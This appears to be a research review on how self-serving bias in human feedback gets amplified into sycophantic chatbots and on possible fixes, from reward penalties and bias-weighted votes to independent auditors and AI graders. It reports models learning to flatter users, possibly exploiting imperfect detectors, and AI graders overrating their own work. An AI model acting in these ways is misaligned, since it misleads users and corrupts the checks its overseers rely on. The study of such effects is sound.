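Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores, and it is large when the penalty for drifting is small. Suppose the chatbot excuses the user in 30 percent of its answers before this training.

| Who judged | Excusing answers before training | After light pressure (β = 1) | After heavier pressure (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the answer excuses | 30% | 41% | 76% |
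| Half excused, half wronged | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| Outsiders | 30% | 21% | 5% |

Among judges whom the other answer excuses, 38 percent still preferred the honest answer, but under heavier training pressure the chatbot gives the honest answer only 24 percent of the time. Training rewards the chatbot for giving the higher-scoring answer more often, so its answers don't match the judges' split.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition that applies when answers of the same kind get different scores. Each answer the chatbot might have given before training is weighted by the exponential of β times its score. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with that weight, meaning that answers showing the behavior have a higher average weight than the rest. Training therefore can't make excuses more common if the chatbot never gave them beforehand. Under light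 pressure (small β), excuses become more common if they score higher on average than honest answers. Under heavy pressure (large β), the highest scores dominate, so a few very high-scoring honest answers could make excuses less common even if excuses score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then show that if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the average score gap between excusing and honest answers equals the average log-odds of choosing the excuse when a pair contains one of each. The average log-odds can favor one kind of answer even when the other gets most of the votes. Suppose excuses win 60 percent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the excuse is outrageous and wins 1 percent. Excuses get 54 percent of the votes overall, yet the average log-odds is about −0.1, slightly in favor of honesty. A developer who only counts how often judges choose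 excuses could therefore misjudge what the reward model will learn.

When judges have different stakes, their pooled choices usually don't fit any single set of scores exactly. The result then holds only if the lean in the votes is large compared with the model's errors.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-*N* selection, the chatbot writes *N* drafts and the user sees the one with the highest score. If 30 percent of drafts excuse the user and every excuse outscores every honest draft, the user gets an excuse whenever at least one draft contains one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 76 percent with 4 drafts and over 99 percent with 16. In this extreme case, even a tiny gap in scores has the same effect as a large one. When the scores of excuses and honest drafts overlap, the shift is smaller and depends on how many excuses are among the top-scoring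 drafts.

### Evidence that the exaggeration happens

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

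They then applied best-of-*N* selection to drafts from another model. Choosing from more drafts made the selected answer agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where the scores had favored agreement, and less often on the other questions. The score gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, as it should under the theory.

After reinforcement learning, the model also agreed with mistakes more often overall. This is a little surprising, since the reward models favored correction on most questions. A minority of questions with large gaps or unusually high-scoring flattery could explain the rise, but the experiments don't establish this. The experiments also used questions with a known right answer. Favoring honesty about the $300 may be harder for a reward model, because it can't draw on learned facts.

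Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured the exaggeration more directly in *BA-DPO* by planting a bias of known size. They signed chatbot answers with first names that suggested a Black or a white person and simulated the votes of 60 annotators. Most of the annotators favored the names that suggested a Black person, while a group of 20 leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the names the majority favored won about 67 percent of the votes. The researchers then trained two models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training raised the models' use of the majority's favored names from about 52 percent of the time to about 99 percent.

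The annotators in this experiment partly disagreed, which weakened the bias in their votes, but enough remained for training to make the behavior almost universal. A similar bias toward excusing people might not spread as completely, because excuses take many forms, while names are an easy pattern for a model to learn.

Reward models can exaggerate a preference even before anyone trains a chatbot on them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

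Small imbalances in the training data may have contributed to the reward models' preference for jargon. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, but the reward models trained on those choices favored jargon much more than people did.

Flattery didn't follow this pattern. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or less often. (AI graders, which were general-purpose chatbots asked to compare answers, chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.) So the evidence that reward models rely on surface features doesn't show that they exaggerate a self-serving moral preference. The better-supported concern is the effect of training a chatbot to raise a score that already slightly favors flattery.

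### Stopping training from making it worse

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They work out the smallest change to the trained chatbot that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the simple case where all excuses score 0.5 too high, the penalty is 0.5. Answers that excuse the user then score the same as answers that don't, and the chatbot excuses the user 30 percent of the time, as it did before training.

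The penalty prevents excuses from rising to 76 percent, but it doesn't bring them down to the 5 percent that impartial outsiders' verdicts would have produced under the same pressure. It also keeps the model close to its starting version, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the flattery in the models they tested was there before preference training began.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that reliably detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit and that a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

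Moral questions pose a further difficulty because the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, which is what the developer collected the verdicts to find out. If the developer instead penalized all agreement, the chatbot would also become less willing to tell people who had behaved well that they had.

### Judges who misreport on purpose

So far, the judges have reported what they think, but a landlord who knows that the tenant should withhold rent may say otherwise to influence the finished chatbot. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a developer can do about this without paying people for honesty.

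One of their examples, recast here in terms of rent, shows how a person can gain by lying. A developer has to choose between two ways of answering. The balanced way is worth 0.5 to a landlord and 0.5 to a tenant, and the one-sided way is worth 0.75 to the landlord and nothing to the tenant. The developer wants the highest total, so it should choose the balanced way, which totals 1.0 rather than 0.75. But suppose the landlord pretends to dislike seeing tenants helped so strongly that the balanced way appears to be worth 0 to him. Its total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses the one-sided way, so the landlord gains 0.25 and the tenant loses 0.5.

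A method is strategyproof if no judge can get a better result for himself by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and his coauthors show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. They prove that under one of them, a single strategic judge can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating his preference about a feature nobody else cares about. This would be harder in an ordinary pipeline that pools all comparisons into one reward model, because there a judge can exaggerate only by repeatedly choosing the same side.

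With *k* judges, no strategyproof method, meaning one where no judge can gain by lying, can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten judges. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one person can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be poor.

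This is a worst-case result, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each judge cares about each feature of an answer, then takes the median judge on each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five judges' weights on favoring landlords are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.1 and the median is 0. If the last judge exaggerates his weight to 8, the average rises to 1.54 but the median stays at 0. Under the method's assumptions, the most a judge can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each judge makes. Two of these assumptions are not very realistic for moral advice, namely that a judge's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the chatbot can vary each feature independently.

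A median also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. If three judges slightly favor landlords, at 0.1 each, and two tenants who fear eviction are at −3 each, the median is 0.1, which favors the landlords. The average would be −1.14, which favors the tenants. Exaggeration is useless under a median because only the middle score counts, but for the same reason the tenants' strong and honest concern counts no more than a mild one would.

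None of this corrects a judge who believes his own biased verdict, and neither does peer prediction. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a report truthful when it matches the judge's own preferences, wherever those preferences came from, so a landlord who has persuaded himself that his biased verdict is right counts as truthful. A median limits the influence of one unusually biased judge, whether or not he is sincere. But if three of the five judges have persuaded themselves of the same view, the median judge is one of them.

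### Giving suspect verdicts less weight

Another approach is to keep all the verdicts but learn less from those that look biased. In ordinary training, every comparison has the same influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI grader estimate the probability *D* that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and turned it into a weight:

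weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (θ − *D*)))

The developer chooses θ, the probability at which the weight falls to a half, and *k*, which sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice that the grader rates 20 percent likely to be biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one rated 80 percent likely gets 0.05. The reward model multiplies the score difference by this weight when it predicts the choice. At the start of training, the second choice therefore changes the scores about a twentieth as much as the first.

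The researchers tested this on questions about well-known errors of reasoning, such as ignoring sample size. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Before training on these choices, the model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time. Ordinary training lowered that to 1.8 percent, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6 percent. With five biased choices for each correct one, the weighted version still reached 53.5 percent.

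Success depended on whether the grader could recognize the error. For the 21 kinds of bias on which the grader was more than 85 percent accurate, the weights raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. The gain was at most 1 point for the four kinds on which it was less than 55 percent accurate. The researchers had also corrected the grader using 20 labeled examples of each bias.

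Most of what made this work is missing for self-serving moral judgment. Nobody has a set of rent disputes with agreed answers that could be used to correct the grader. The grader is given the question, the answers and the landlord's choice, but no information about his two apartments, and an honest dissenter would make the same choice. It can only judge whether the chosen answer looks biased, which in a moral dispute comes close to judging whether the answer is wrong.

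The grader could discount votes that aren't biased. Suppose only outsiders judge the $300 case in the worked example, so there is no self-serving bias to remove, and 38 percent of them choose the excuse. If the grader gives each of those choices a weight of 0.05 and every other choice 0.95, the reward model scores the honest answer higher by about 4.3 instead of 0.5. It would have learned the same gap from unweighted votes if only 1 or 2 percent of outsiders had preferred the excuse, so the developer would have turned an ordinary disagreement into near-unanimity. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend it only for errors that psychologists have studied for a long time.

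### Estimating the stake and subtracting it

A developer that knows its judges' stakes can weight their votes to reduce the bias. Suppose 80 percent of the judges in the $300 case are people whom the answer excuses and 20 percent are people who were wronged. Together they choose the excuse 53 percent of the time. Counting each wronged judge's vote four times gives both groups equal influence and lowers the figure to 40 percent, close to the outsiders' 38 percent. Like cancellation, this requires judges from both sides with stakes of similar strength.

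When everybody leans the same way, there is no opposing group to give more weight to. In the experiment with names, all the simulated groups also favored women's names. A method that gives more weight to whichever group the model serves worst removed only 4 to 8 percent of the resulting shift.

Ferrara and colleagues propose adding a bias term for each annotator to the training formula, much like the stake term above. The developer declares which feature of an answer might attract bias. Training then estimates how much each annotator favors that feature and keeps this part of the preference out of the chatbot. In the experiment with names, the method removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that ordinary training had caused. In a dataset from 227 real annotators, where the declared feature was length, it removed about half of the extra length.

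But Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't reveal how biased a group of annotators is as a whole. If the annotators have judged enough of the same comparisons, their votes show only how biased each one is relative to the others. Adding 1 to every annotator's bias and subtracting 1 from the merit of the favored answers leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If 62 percent of judges choose the excuse, the excuse may be better by 0.5 and the judges impartial, or it may be worse by 0.5 and the judges may have a self-serving bias of 1.0 toward it.

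User feedback is even harder to correct. Users normally rate only their own conversations, so no two users judge the same comparison. Without further assumptions, researchers can't tell from the ratings which users are more biased.

Something other than the votes must therefore set the overall level. By default, the method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting version of the chatbot, which raises the same problem as the penalty on agreement. The developer can instead choose a target. An even split between men's and women's names is easy to defend as a target, but nobody knows what share of users who ask about their own conduct should be told they did nothing wrong.

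Ferrara and colleagues suggest a third possibility: estimating the level from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. If 390 outsiders judged the $300 case and 38 percent chose the excuse, the developer would know that the honest answer is better by about 0.5, give or take 0.2. The developer could then compare this estimate with the verdicts of the people the excuse favors to find the size of their stake.

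An estimate from one case may not apply to others. The woman's stake in keeping $300 does little to predict how a landlord will judge rent disputes, so the developer would need impartial verdicts on a range of cases. It would also have to label which answers benefit which judges, and AI graders often disagree even about which of two answers agrees more with the user. A developer with enough impartial judges to do all this might do better to have them judge the cases from the start.

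## Choosing judges with less at stake

Few people are impartial about everything, so a developer has to decide which stakes to remove and which to accept. It can hire people with no part in the dispute, pair judges whose interests conflict, convene a panel that resembles the public, or have an AI grader apply written principles.

| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost | Evidence |
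|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved third parties | The judge's gain from the dispute | The wish to please whoever hires and pays | Finding them, and paying enough for careful work | A large field experiment on pollution audits |
| Paired judges with opposed interests | Answers that suit only one side | Interests that neither judge has | Two or more judges per case, and possible deadlock | Experiments with simulated people |
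| Representative panel | The developer's choice of who judges | Interests that most of the public shares | Few judgments for the money | Little that bears on self-serving bias |
| AI graders with written principles | Rent, wages and personal history | Bias learned from people, possible favor for their own outputs, and the stakes of whoever wrote the principles | Low per verdict | Many studies, partly in conflict |

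### Auditors the client doesn't choose

An annotator who has never been a landlord gains nothing when a tenant keeps paying rent, but she may still gain by pleasing the company that hired her. Evidence on how much this second stake can matter comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit an audit every year, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

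Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, and in the second year the auditors whose readings came closest to theirs earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

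Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, that share was 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, lower. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a second report on the experiment, found that auditors in the old system reported 73 percent of airborne particle readings as just under the limit, while repeat measurements put only 19 percent there. In the new system the figures were 39 and 14 percent, so some misreporting probably continued. The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

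Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor assigned by lottery can still take a bribe if nobody repeats her readings, and repeat readings do little if a reputation for leniency helps her win the next contract. Pay also mattered. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped measurements. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, which made an honest audit cost nearly twice what plants had paid before.

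AI companies are in much the same position as the plants when they select and pay the people who judge their models. These people include annotators and outside evaluators, whose findings Anthropic uses in its launch decisions. The Gujarat experiment gives a good reason not to rely on such evaluators' integrity alone. It doesn't show that they slant their findings, though, and some may care more about their standing with other researchers than about the next contract.

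Under a comparable arrangement, AI companies would pay into a fund run by an outside body. That body would draw evaluators by lottery from a qualified list, pay them the same whatever they concluded, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the work. The repeat work would be less informative than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the smoke again, because a second team judging whether a tenant should withhold rent can only agree or disagree with the first.

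The lottery would still be useful when there is no right answer to check judgments against. Suppose a company chooses half its evaluators and a lottery chooses the rest, and both groups judge the same answers. If the evaluators the company chose are more favorable on average, the gap measures the effect of its control over hiring, whether because it picked lenient people or because they hoped to be picked again.

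### Judges who want opposite things

For questions about rent, an AI developer may struggle to find enough judges with no stake. It could instead pair a landlord with a tenant and accept only answers that both can tolerate. Averaging their votes would cancel out their biases only if their stakes were about equally strong. Giving each of them a veto avoids this problem, because the tenant can block an answer however much the landlord has to lose.

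Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used simulated people instead of human judges to veto answers during training. A frozen copy of the model reads a user's account of a conflict and picks three other people the advice could affect. The model being trained drafts ten answers, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then simulates the user and the three others, and records who would accept and who would veto each answer. Training favors answers that all four accept over answers that any of them vetoes.

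The researchers applied the method to four families of models and report large changes.

| Measure | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of a user's stated plan to do harm | 0% | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a poster whom Reddit's top reply blamed | 0% | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both people when each tells their side | 0% | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from people's approval rate on general advice | 0 points | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

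The first and last rows count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved.

Training lowered one of the models' approval of users only when it included simulated people. Before training, the model approved of users in 83 percent of its clear answers on general advice. After training on its own choices between pairs of answers, without simulated people, it approved in 89 percent, a difference that could be chance. After training with simulated people, it approved in 49 percent, close to the 50 percent found among human advisers. Merely telling the model to consider the people affected lowered the figure to 68 percent.

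The vetoes didn't determine how often the model should side with users, though. Its approval rate kept falling over three rounds of training, from 83 to 70 to 45 percent, and the researchers had tuned the method on separate data to match the human rate. As with efforts to subtract annotators' bias, something other than the verdicts had to set the overall rate.

Vetoes can also rule out every answer. When the researchers first tried their settings on a Llama model, its simulated people rejected every draft, so there was nothing to learn from. A real landlord and tenant could deadlock in the same way. In the Reddit test, the trained model also more often blamed posters whom readers had cleared.

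The experiment supports considering the other side's point of view, but a simulated landlord has no rent to lose, so the experiment doesn't test whether people with opposed interests correct each other. Hatgis-Kessell and her coauthors cite a closer human parallel, a large evaluation by Stray and others (2026) in which an answer to a contested political question counts as good if people with opposing views approve of it.

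Real pairs would also protect only the interests they represent. A landlord and a tenant might both welcome advice to pay for heating repairs with a public grant that neither is entitled to.

### Panels that resemble the public

A representative panel may have a claim to decide a contested question, but this doesn't make its members impartial. Representative selection stops the developer from picking the judges it prefers, and it includes each interest in rough proportion to its share of the public. If 35 of 100 panelists rent their homes and 5 are landlords, tenants' interests will usually outweigh landlords'. That may be fair in a vote, but it doesn't show which advice is morally better.

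Panelists may also share a stake. Most of them can imagine asking a chatbot about something they did, so they may all prefer one that is gentle with the person asking. A larger panel would have the same preference.

Panels are expensive for the number of judgments they produce. OpenAI's public panel produced at most 20,000 reviews. Panels are therefore better suited to revising a written rule than to training a reward model on every subject users raise.

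### AI graders that favor their own outputs

Unlike a human rater, an AI grader has no rent to pay, no past misconduct to excuse, such as keeping a roommate's money, and no need to win another contract. It is also cheap enough to use on millions of answers, applying the same principles to each. But it may show self-preference, scoring its own outputs higher than they deserve. If a company used its current model to grade drafts from the next one, self-preference could lead the current model to reward the new one for resembling it.

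Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, and the mean gap was 1.22 places. The gap was about half as large for simulated consultations with patients. Every model ranked the same answers, so better answers alone can't explain the gap.

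The earlier study *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with a reference panel of three strong models. A small Llama model chose its own answers 21.6 percentage points more often than the panel chose them. For a Llama model about nine times larger, the difference was 0.4 points.

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues challenged this kind of evidence in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a reanalysis of four such studies, including *Beyond the Surface*. They point out that a model that can't solve a problem will often be bad at judging answers to it, so it may only be guessing when it votes for its own wrong answer. To account for this, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the extra support the model gave its own answer as self-preference.

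On math problems, one large Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 54.1 percent. After the researchers subtracted the probability it gave other models' inferior answers, 20.0 percentage points remained. The same subtraction left nothing for a small Llama model. Across the four studies, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

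A large reduction was to be expected, because the original measure included all the support a grader gave its own inferior answers, and a grader choosing at random would have scored 50 percent. The remainder is more informative. On the helpfulness questions that *Beyond the Surface* also used, it rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen models to 11.9 points for one with 32 billion parameters. *Beyond the Surface* had instead found less bias in larger models. The disagreement matters because developers tend to use large models as graders.

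Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, controlled for difficulty in another way, and more of the effect remained. They asked graders whether computer programs had passed particular tests, then checked the answers by running the programs. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. When the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero. Another OpenAI model had an overall ratio of 6, but a ratio of about 1 among the hardest programs.

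On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of other models. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote among five graders from different developers reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

AI judges can favor work labeled as their own even when they show no preference for their own unlabeled work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 and scored one another's selections out of 7. The models wrote no text, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that used two neighboring scores for at least 81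 percent of their ratings. But a selection scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, also found that a model's preference follows the identity it is told it has. GPT-4o paired GPT with good words and Gemini with bad ones 94 percent of the time when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and less than 1 percent of the time when they told it that it was Gemini.

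Developers should therefore hide authorship from graders, although revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference in the medical study. Some graders may not have recognized their own names, since Lehr and her coauthors found that some models can't identify themselves until a prompt tells them which model they are.

Hiding names won't solve the problem for moral verdicts. Suppose a model has learned that tenants should keep paying rent whatever happens. It will give that advice as a chatbot and prefer it as a grader, even when another model wrote it. Ansari's comparison could count this as self-preference, although the model is just applying the same moral view in both roles. The check that Roytburg and colleagues used can't distinguish the two either, because it requires knowing which answers are worse.

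A grader from another company helps only if it learned different views, and it may not have. Developers train many graders on human feedback, so users who rewarded excuses may have taught several companies' models to reward them too. The evidence is indirect. In the study of reward models' surface preferences, AI graders chose the more flattering answer much more often than people did. The model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on its own choices became no less approving. Neither result shows that self-serving human judges caused this bias. But if graders share a bias, a majority vote among them won't remove it.

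### The people who write the principles

Written principles can counteract a grader's habits by specifying what to look for, but they also move the moral decision to the people who write them. A landlord who favors landlords affects the comparisons he judges, while someone who writes the principle "advise tenants to keep paying rent" affects every tenant who asks.

Anthropic and OpenAI each write the principles for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the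 foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company argues that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover.

Both companies describe some outside input, though neither gave outsiders the final say. Anthropic said it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models while writing the constitution. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec partly in response to its public panel.

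Critics can object that a company has a conflict of interest when it writes the rules for its own AI. Rules that make the AI cautious protect the company from blame, and rules that make it agreeable keep customers. Even a rule that puts human oversight first helps the company keep control of its product, because the company does much of the overseeing. Its staff may sincerely believe in such a rule but have examined it less critically than one that would cost them money.

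A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. The case for oversight depends on what models might do, and it would be the same if a charity had written the document. Company staff also know more than most outsiders about how their models fail.

Still, the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors but not their pollution limits, which were set by law. An AI company can write the standard itself, choose the grader that applies it, and hire the evaluators who check the outcome.

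Publishing the principles helps because anyone can read a rule and work out who gains from it, which they can't do with a rater's recorded click. A company could also let an outside panel decide the few rules where its own interest is most obvious, such as how its chatbot should advise a user considering suing the company.

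## Wording the question and preparing the judge

A developer that has to keep its current judges can still change what they read before a case and what they are asked about it. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from experiments on people who weren't judging chatbot answers.

### Warning people about the bias

Miazek and Bocian suspected that people could correct self-interest bias if they noticed it. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested this in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* by explaining the bias to people before they made a judgment.

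In the first study, 688 Americans typed tongue twisters against the clock. (The paper's abstract gives 668, but the statistics match 688.) The researchers told each of them that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant, who was fictitious. A "decider", also fictitious, then divided a £1 penalty between the two. A fair decider took 75 pence from the real participant and 25 pence from the fictitious one. An unfair decider did the reverse. Participants then rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy the decider was.

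Before learning the outcome, half of the participants read about self-interest bias and a way to avoid it, which was to judge people by whether they had broken a norm such as fairness. They also answered two true-or-false questions about the reading.

| Average rating out of 7 | Unfair decider who saved them money | Fair decider who cost them money |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.35 | 3.88 |
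| Explanation | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the explanation eliminated the bias, because the gap in the second row could be due to chance. The explanation reduced the bias, but the ratings don't show that people became impartial. An impartial person should rate a fair decider clearly above an unfair one, and people who had read the explanation rated the two about the same. Some may also have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, because they had just read how they ought to judge.

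The last study, with 641 people, used the same explanation and found no benefit. Participants read stories about people who cheated in an exam, took a bribe or broke software copyright. They rated the wrongdoer 3.04 when they imagined gaining from the wrongdoing and 2.67 when they didn't. Neither the explanation nor a requirement to justify their ratings reliably changed this gap, and combining the two didn't help.

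Lu and colleagues think the results differ because one decider in the first study had acted fairly, whereas everyone in the later stories had done wrong. A reminder about fairness should raise the rating of a fair decider and lower that of an unfair one, which would counteract the bias. If both people did wrong, the same reminder should lower both ratings and leave the gap unchanged. If they are right, the explanation made people pay more attention to fairness but didn't teach them to discount their own gain.

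Chance is another possible explanation. If the true effect was as large as it appeared in the first study, the last study had roughly an 85 percent chance of detecting it. That study was a weaker test of the combination, because the researchers divided its 641 participants among twelve conditions.

A warning might therefore help the landlord with two apartments when one answer is plainly fairer and he only has to notice it. It would probably help less when he can defend both answers, or when he thinks his bias is justified, as many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants did.

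### Asking for reasons or for objections

Many annotation forms ask judges to explain their choices. Kunda's review gave some reason to expect this to help, but the people in the experiments it covered had no reason to want a particular answer. Lu and colleagues ran three studies, with 2,239 participants, on people who did have such a reason.

In the first of these studies, 967 people played the penalty game, and half knew they would have to explain their ratings in writing. In the second, 644 people read the stories about wrongdoing, and half expected to explain themselves in an audio-recorded interview. Neither requirement reduced the bias. In the third, all 628 participants expected an interview, and the researchers told half of them to justify their ratings by norms of justice. The bias persisted, and mentioning justice made no difference. The study can't show whether expecting an interview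 had an effect, because every participant expected one.

The requirement may have been too weak to matter. In the second study, even people who had heard nothing about an interview thought it fairly likely that they would have to explain themselves (4.61 on a seven-point scale, against 5.50 for those who expected an interview). Participants were also anonymous and had little to lose by giving a poor explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest testing accountability to peers, superiors or the public. But the result also fits Kunda's account, in which people reach the conclusion they want by constructing a justification for it, which they can then easily write down.

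These studies also suggest that imagined stakes matter more than earlier evidence implied. Bocian and Wojciszke found no effect of imagined interests among 64 students, but imagined gains raised ratings of wrongdoers by 0.37 to 0.39 points in three of Lu's studies, each with more than 600 people. The earlier study was probably too small to detect such a difference. A developer could therefore compare several wordings cheaply with imagined stakes, then test the best one with real money.

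Asking for objections may work better than asking for reasons. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had people playing opposing litigants list the weaknesses of their own case, which brought their expectations closer together and made them more likely to settle. The landlord could likewise be asked to write down the strongest objection a tenant would make to his choice before submitting it. This would partly make up for the lopsided search that Kunda describes. But a litigant has a reason to take the weaknesses of his case seriously, since overrating it may leave him with a worse settlement, whereas the landlord loses nothing by writing a feeble objection and keeping his answer.

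### Choosing without knowing one's place

In 1971, twenty years after describing the competent judge, Rawls proposed a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. They could be entirely selfish and still choose fairly, because they couldn't tell which principles would favor them.

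*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step version of this reasoning that Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman introduced in 2019. People first imagine that they have an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects, and say what they would want purely for themselves. They then read the ordinary version of the dilemma and say what is morally right. A comparison group does only the second step.

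In one of the 2019 experiments, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Some first imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people. The others imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, so they also had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but not impartially. The first group was more likely to approve of saving the nine. In another experiment, participants chose between giving $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness and giving it to an Indian charity that would help more people. Huang told Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) that people who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

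The 2021 paper tested the exercise on a dispute in which people had different interests. A hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whichever of them gets it will live to 80. Someone behind the veil has a 50 percent chance of being either patient, so they can expect an average of 7.5 more years if the older patient gets the ventilator (half of 15) and 27.5 if the younger one does (half of 55).

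The table shows how many of the 1,778 participants in the larger of two studies thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

| Age of participant | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 55% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups fell from 32 points to 8. In the researchers' main analysis, which excluded people who had failed comprehension questions, 62 percent of the oldest group accepted priority for the younger patient after the exercise. But more people failed in the veil group, so the figures for all participants are the safer comparison. Only 156 participants were 60 or over, so the size of the change is uncertain.

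Huang and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the exercise removed self-serving bias among older people. But younger people also had an interest in the outcome, and the exercise didn't make them less willing to favor the young. Their interest may never have influenced them. Or the exercise may have reduced self-interest in every group while also pushing everyone towards saving more years of life, and the two effects cancelled out among the young.

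### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

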